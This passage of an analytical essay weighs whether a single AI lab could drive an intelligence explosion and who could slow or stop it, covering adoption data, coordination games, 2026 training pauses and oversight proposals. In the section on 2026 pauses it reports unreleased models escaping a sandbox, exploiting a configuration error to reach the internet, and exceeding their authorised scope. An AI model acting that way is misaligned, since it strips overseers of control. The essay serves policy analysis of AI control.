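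The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first covers the original 50 problems and the second covers a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can explain only a little of the gain. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would have meant a score of only about 9% on the remaining problems.

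These answers could be checked without any customer using them. But the improvement still depended on growing computing power and on mathematicians who wrote the problems, so it does not show what an isolated laboratory could do. A test with definite answers also gives little evidence about the ability to choose which problems are worth solving.

Medicine moves much more slowly. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. In the 14 months between the two FrontierMath scores, a 10-year programme of trials would have been about 12% complete. Even if AI designed a perfect drug on the first day, patients would still have to wait for the trials, which would delay AI's effects. The wait would also delay its capability, because the trials show which of its predictions about human bodies were right. In the earlier example of a 17-month takeoff,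 AI might receive no complete results from trials that began during the takeoff. It could learn from old trials and from cells in a dish, but success in a dish is an imperfect guide to success in patients, so Goodhart's problem would arise again.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, describes a METR study of Anthropic that also concerned well-specified tasks. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. Even if the finding is right, doubling the pace would bring two years of progress in one, which is well short of an explosion. The finding also doesn't cover progress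 on badly specified tasks, which are the ones that concern Reed.

Narayanan accepts part of this. He thinks self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because developers can measure speed and efficiency directly. He does not expect similar gains in creativity, because nobody has a clear test for it. If he is right, a laboratory could multiply its automated researchers without giving them better ideas. That would matter a great deal for AI research, where a few large ideas have produced most past gains in efficiency.

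### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument that AI will change the world gradually. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as those did.

Their framework separates stages that run at different speeds. Researchers find new methods, companies turn them into products, and individuals begin to use those products. Last, organisations change how they work and governments change their laws. Narayanan's main example of the last stage is how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came roughly 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

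Organisations, habits and laws slow the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives examples from organisations and habit. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Laws add delay, often for good reason, by forbidding some uses of AI or requiring a professional to take responsibility.

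Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most tests give the same score to an AI that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first AI the tasks it succeeds at, but the second would be nearly useless without supervision.

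Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about the effects of AI. They write in their original essay that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Taken alone, the argument is therefore compatible with an explosion in capability inside one company, followed by decades of adjustment outside it.

But they also do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. Some of these obstacles would be as hard for many actors as for one. For example, Narayanan notes that chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and wider adoption would not change that. Such limits are a reason to doubt that superintelligence could do everything people imagine, but they do not show that developing it takes collective effort.

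Their position on self-improvement has become more specific. In the 2025 guide, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework applies unless something like self-improvement causes a sharp break with the past. Two months later, in response to Anthropic's figures on automated research, he argued that AI could complete every clearly defined research task without causing an intelligence explosion, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also warned that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could end human control, and he considered it a good target for regulation.

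AI Futures Project replies that an explosion would need only AI laboratories to adopt AI, and that they face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models. Hospitals and factories could take decades to adopt AI without slowing the explosion. The reply is persuasive about capability, since a laboratory can adopt its own AI whether or not anyone else does. The laboratory's own staff may still slow its work, as delays in reviewing AI-written code show.

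The same reply is less convincing about effects. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, as a sign that AI can spread without institutions choosing it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which many reported uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two sides count different things as adoption, and more important uses seem to spread more slowly.

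### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment* (2026), report on the results. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from about 18% to 22%, and a change of wording can't explain the rise because the question stayed the same. If the share kept growing by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half of all firms in a little under five years. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach half in a little over three years. Either way, most firms would still not use AI at the end of a 17-month takeoff that started now.

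This survey counts firms, most of which are small, and does not measure how much they use AI. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank with thousands of AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is more informative about large companies, though it relies on what respondents say about their own employers. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, though some of those companies may have gained more than before.

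The surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change in the economy. They also show that capability can get far ahead of adoption, since the Census figure rose by only about four points while AI went from failing FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving most of it. But they are a poor test of Reed's argument, because a laboratory needs varied and informative feedback, and a few firms that use AI intensively might provide more of it than millions that use it occasionally.

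### How slow adoption could slow capability

Slow adoption could hold back a laboratory's research by leaving it with less revenue or less data. But the estimates for Anthropic suggest that a laboratory with enough cash could go without revenue throughout a short takeoff.

Customer data might matter sooner. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to persuade customers to try a product, watch how they use it and train a better model on the results. A 17-month takeoff leaves time for two such rounds, while the laboratory could make more than 70 weekly improvements in its own research methods. If general ability depended on customers' data, it would improve much more slowly than ability in AI research.

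The isolated laboratory could still study the records it collected before losing its customers. AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to extract useful knowledge from so many. However, many conversations end before anyone learns whether the advice worked, so an AI would learn more from them about what people ask than about what succeeds. The records might also go out of date, because companies change their work in response to AI.

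For a software-driven explosion in AI research, these shortages probably matter little. The laboratory uses its own products, as Reed acknowledges for programming, and can run experiments to see whether a method works. It could therefore finish the explosion first and seek practice in other fields afterwards, with systems that learn much faster than today's. Reed expects such systems to fail outside the data centre, just as his elaborate plans for a board game fail within minutes of play. They might well fail at first, but how long they kept failing would depend on how quickly they learned and how many people were willing to let them try again.

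An explosion that made AI superhuman at most work would need more partners, though not necessarily all at once. A laboratory could replace a firm that refused to share its data if many others did similar work, but it would have less choice if one organisation held most of the useful records. Reed gives the example of Ukraine, whose wartime experience with drones gives it information that no AI company could generate. Such an organisation could delay progress in its own field but could do little to stop a laboratory from improving at AI research.

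## Whether the effort could be withdrawn

A shortage of chips or data would hold a laboratory back regardless of what anyone wanted, but people could also hold it back on purpose. Investors can withhold funding, a government can ban the research, and a laboratory can halt its own training runs. Someone has to choose each of these actions, which usually involves some sacrifice and often means stopping while rivals continue.

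### Chalmers's defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) leaves room for such choices when he restates Good's argument in *The Singularity*. He predicts human-level AI, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI far more intelligent still, but he makes each prediction only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered anything that prevents an explosion, he would be claiming only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

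*Situational* defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of energy. *Motivational* defeaters are either disinclination, when nobody wants to go on, or active prevention, when somebody wants to stop the others. If a chip maker refuses to sell to a laboratory, the defeater is motivational, even though the laboratory experiences it as a shortage of chips.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. He expects energy and money to suffice for many generations of superhuman AI. Governments might prevent its development by legal, financial or military means, but perhaps not indefinitely. Superhuman AI might itself decline to build successors, because its designers made it that way or because it saw no benefit to itself. A single system that did want successors could undo this restraint if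 it came first, though the others might keep it in check if it came later.

The usual reply is that competition makes stopping pointless. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government would prevent AI that could lead to an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such AI first. By the same reasoning, a company that stops falls behind its competitors, and the explosion happens anyway under somebody else's control.

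### Whether anyone has to build it

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the assumption that people will build whatever is technically possible and profitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers who had begun to combine DNA from different organisms arranged a moratorium on their own work, then agreed on rules that prohibited some experiments. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, though Grace knows of no international agreement that forbids it.

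These cases show that technology isn't inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. A country that abstains from cloning can reverse its decision ten years later and lose little, but a laboratory that expects to compress years of progress into months may believe that a latecomer will never catch up. Regulators can also observe a vaccine trial or a fertility clinic much more easily than a data centre's computations. Grace's example of penicillin is a case of neglect, which doesn't describe AI. Nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 11 years after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect.

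Her argument about coordination is stronger. Slowing AI would not necessarily require a world treaty that everybody is tempted to break, because many people can make the same choice when each of them prefers it. If developers believed that building a certain system would probably kill them, having rivals would give them no reason to build it first.

### When rivals push and when they wait

Grace uses a two-player game to show how the incentives change with the danger. Here the players are laboratories that can push ahead or slow down. A laboratory that pushes loses 1 unit. If either laboratory pushes, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a laboratory that pushed alone takes 10 from the other. Grace works out the case of a 50% chance of catastrophe. The 20% column applies her numbers to a smaller risk.

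| What the two laboratories do | Payoff to this laboratory at 20% risk | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| It pushes, the rival slows down | 5 | −1 |
| It slows down, the rival pushes | −10 | −10 |
| Both push | −3 | −6 |

At 20% risk, a laboratory does better by pushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore push and get −3, although they would get 0 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down would not help, because each would gain by breaking it. Only a penalty, or somebody with the power to enforce the promise, would change the result.

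At 50% risk, each laboratory still pushes if it expects the other to push, but assurance that the other will slow down is now enough for it to prefer slowing down too. With Grace's numbers, this holds for any risk between 45% and 90%. The laboratories always push below that range and never push above it.

However, at 50% risk, a laboratory should slow down only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could do the damage by pushing, it would need to be about 95% confident in each. Disagreement about the risk is also a problem, because the least worried laboratory can lead the others to push. If one laboratory puts the risk at 20%, it will push regardless, and a rival that puts it at 50% will then push too.

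Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and a small change in the rules can reverse the advice. In another of her models, laboratories divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one laboratory's safety work also benefits the other. In her example, a laboratory does best by putting all its effort into safety, even when unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed. So it isn't obvious that a developer should race when its rivals do, though developers may well believe they should.

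### Build-ups that outlast enthusiasm

New factories take too long to build to help a short takeoff, and the same delays mean that earlier orders would still be arriving after people had changed their minds. Anthropic cannot get out of most of its computing contracts, and lenders have promised money in stages as equipment arrives. Owners also have a reason to finish factories they have started. In the earlier example, a $20 billion factory would earn only $5 billion if demand collapsed. An owner who had already spent $16 billion would still complete it, because spending the last $4 billion would bring in $5 billion.

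If research is paused to slow AI, the stock of chips continues to grow. A laboratory whose computing capacity doubles every seven months, as the world's does, has about 15% more after six weeks. It can then complete a three-month training run nearly two weeks sooner, which recovers part of the lost time. After a year's pause, it would have 3.3 times as much computing capacity and could run 3.3 times as many automated researchers as soon as research resumed. A long pause that stops only research might therefore be followed by a faster explosion, though the laboratory might also have learned how to control it.

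The two kinds of withdrawal also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A laboratory can restart training in a day, but a chip maker that has cancelled a factory and sent the builders home may need years to get the capacity back.

### What developers stopped in 2026

Several developers did withdraw effort in 2026, though never all of it.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Releases during the stop or after it |
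|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's training of new models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the run | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| August | Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November |
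| October | Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The same two models |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

OpenAI's pauses in training followed accidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. *Path to Astra*, a statement OpenAI published in September, gives the dates. That month, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI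 training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The shelved release also involved a concern about control. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released the next versions within two months of that report, and Google released a new model, Gemini Neon, at about the same time, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

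Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes its August pause, when it stopped using some of the simulated tasks on which its models practise and halted outside tests of their hacking ability. Unlike that pause, its delay in November did not follow an accident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted better security and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to making them safer, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

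These cases show that a developer can stop much of its own research within days without asking a supplier or an investor. They also suggest that stopping need not frighten investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. However, the sceptical Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The prospectus had also told investors about the delay beforehand, so the rise may have had little to do with it.

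Every pause was short, though, and each company decided for itself when the problem was solved. OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. A rival that slowed down in response to the pause could have stayed slow for twice as long as the pause lasted. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay either, since they never saw the original schedule and will not see the new run begin. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk provides some assurance, but probably not enough to persuade a competitor to give up its own lead.

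### What developers and governments promised

Developers' promises in 2026 were mostly consistent with the payoff table. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, a condition the blog's author expects never to be met. Anthropic's delay in November went further than either promise required, since Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

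Many of the people who do the research want the option of slowing it down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and warned that nobody yet had the technical or political tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for an immediate pause or threaten to stop work.

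On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their firm commitments covered only the evaluators. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Evaluators do not themselves slow development, but they could provide the assurance that a joint slowdown needs if rivals trusted their reports.

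Governments promised less. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press called the accord an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. It might help reveal a dangerous acceleration, but it gives nobody new power to stop one.

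### How much one developer slows the field

Suppose a developer makes a fifth of the field's advances and stops all its research for six weeks. The field then loses a fifth of six weeks' progress, or a little over one week. Anthropic stopped much less of its research than that, because its smaller experiments continued.

A loss of this size would not be visible in yearly capability trends. If Anthropic had doubled its pace, as METR estimated, and then stopped completely for six weeks, its progress over the year would still have been nearly 1.8 times the old rate. OpenAI's 11-day pause would have reduced a doubling to 1.94 times the old rate. Estimates of this kind are too rough to detect such differences, especially since new models arrive in jumps several months apart. Neither continued growth through 2026 nor a brief flattening would therefore be evidence of whether the pauses worked.

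A leader may have more influence than its share of research suggests, because others learn from its models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. The leading US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that attributes the smaller gap to *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American laboratories withheld new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have nothing newer to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

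That estimate rests on little evidence, and the dependence may not last. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%. If so, the American lead should grow, but a pause in the United States would do less to slow developers in China. Holding back releases also does nothing to slow an explosion inside a laboratory, which can still use its unreleased models for research.

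One developer can also influence others by example. Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and job candidates praise it, other companies copy it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that others copy this too. Both effects may be real, but the events of 2026 show more clearly that companies copy promises than that they copy delays. A few hours after Amodei announced his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. These limits would be a much larger restriction than the delay, but so far they are only a proposal.

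A developer can stop for about as long as its lead before a rival catches up, which for American companies is a few months at most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. Much of this dispute is about how long a slowdown has to last, because the United States may be able to slow down for a few months without China, but almost certainly not for many years.

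### Delays that recur

A single pause postpones an explosion by roughly the length of the pause. A delay that applies to every new model could also slow the explosion, because the delay recurs each time AI improves AI.

Anthropic has adopted a short delay of this kind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much each new model would have to improve on the last for software progress to reach ten times today's pace, if training took no time.

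| Wait before a new model may help to build the next | Most generations in a year | Improvement needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 2-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | About 20-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | About 100-fold |

A legally required 60-day wait would thus limit an explosion far more than a single pause of the same length. But a laboratory could keep working with the previous model and make it cheaper to run. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts. Under a law, someone outside the company would have to define safety research and check that the laboratory kept to the definition.

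### Who could stop what

| Who withdraws | How soon it takes effect | Explosion on existing chips | Explosion that needs new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Years, or sooner if it also stops servicing machines | Continues | Slows eventually |
| TSMC | Months | Continues | Stalls until others can replace it |
| New investors | Months to years | Continues if the laboratory has enough cash | Slows as existing orders run out |
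| The laboratory's power or data-centre supplier | Hours to days | Stops, unless the laboratory can move | Stops in that laboratory |
| The leading developer | Days | Stops there, and rivals continue | The same |
| All frontier developers | Days | Stops until somebody else catches up | The same |
| The US government | Days to months after a decision | Stops in the United States | Slows almost everywhere |

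A sole supplier of chips could block an intelligence explosion only if the explosion needed new chips.

The US government could stop more of the effort than any other actor, because most frontier developers and most AI computing power are in the US. It could order a halt or have the power cut off without the companies' agreement. Chinese developers could continue, though some months behind and with far fewer chips. Stopping them would also require action by China's government. Neither government has announced that it wants to stop.

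Few actors could stop a software-driven explosion by withdrawing their effort. The laboratory has already bought or leased its chips, and it can rely on its own cash and ideas. If everyone who signed the July letter refused to work today, frontier research would suffer badly, but a strike would stop much less once AI systems do the research. The decision to continue would then rest with a few executives, the companies that supply electricity and data centres, and the government. A power company has little reason to cut off a customer that pays its bills, and may not know what the customer is doing.

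The government may not know either. Chan and colleagues therefore want it to place auditors inside frontier companies and require reports on how much research AI does and how fast capabilities grow. They also recommend preparing in advance a speed limit on capability growth, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and tools for verifying international agreements. They warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). The chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

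How soon that window closes depends on the shape of the explosion. Suppose a government needs six months to notice an explosion and six more to stop it. In the 17-month example, software would by then be about 13 times as good as at the start. Without intervention it would be more than 300 times as good five months later, so the government would prevent most of the gain. In the earlier example of a burst that fades, the laboratory completes eight doublings in just over eight months, so the government would act about four months too late to prevent them.
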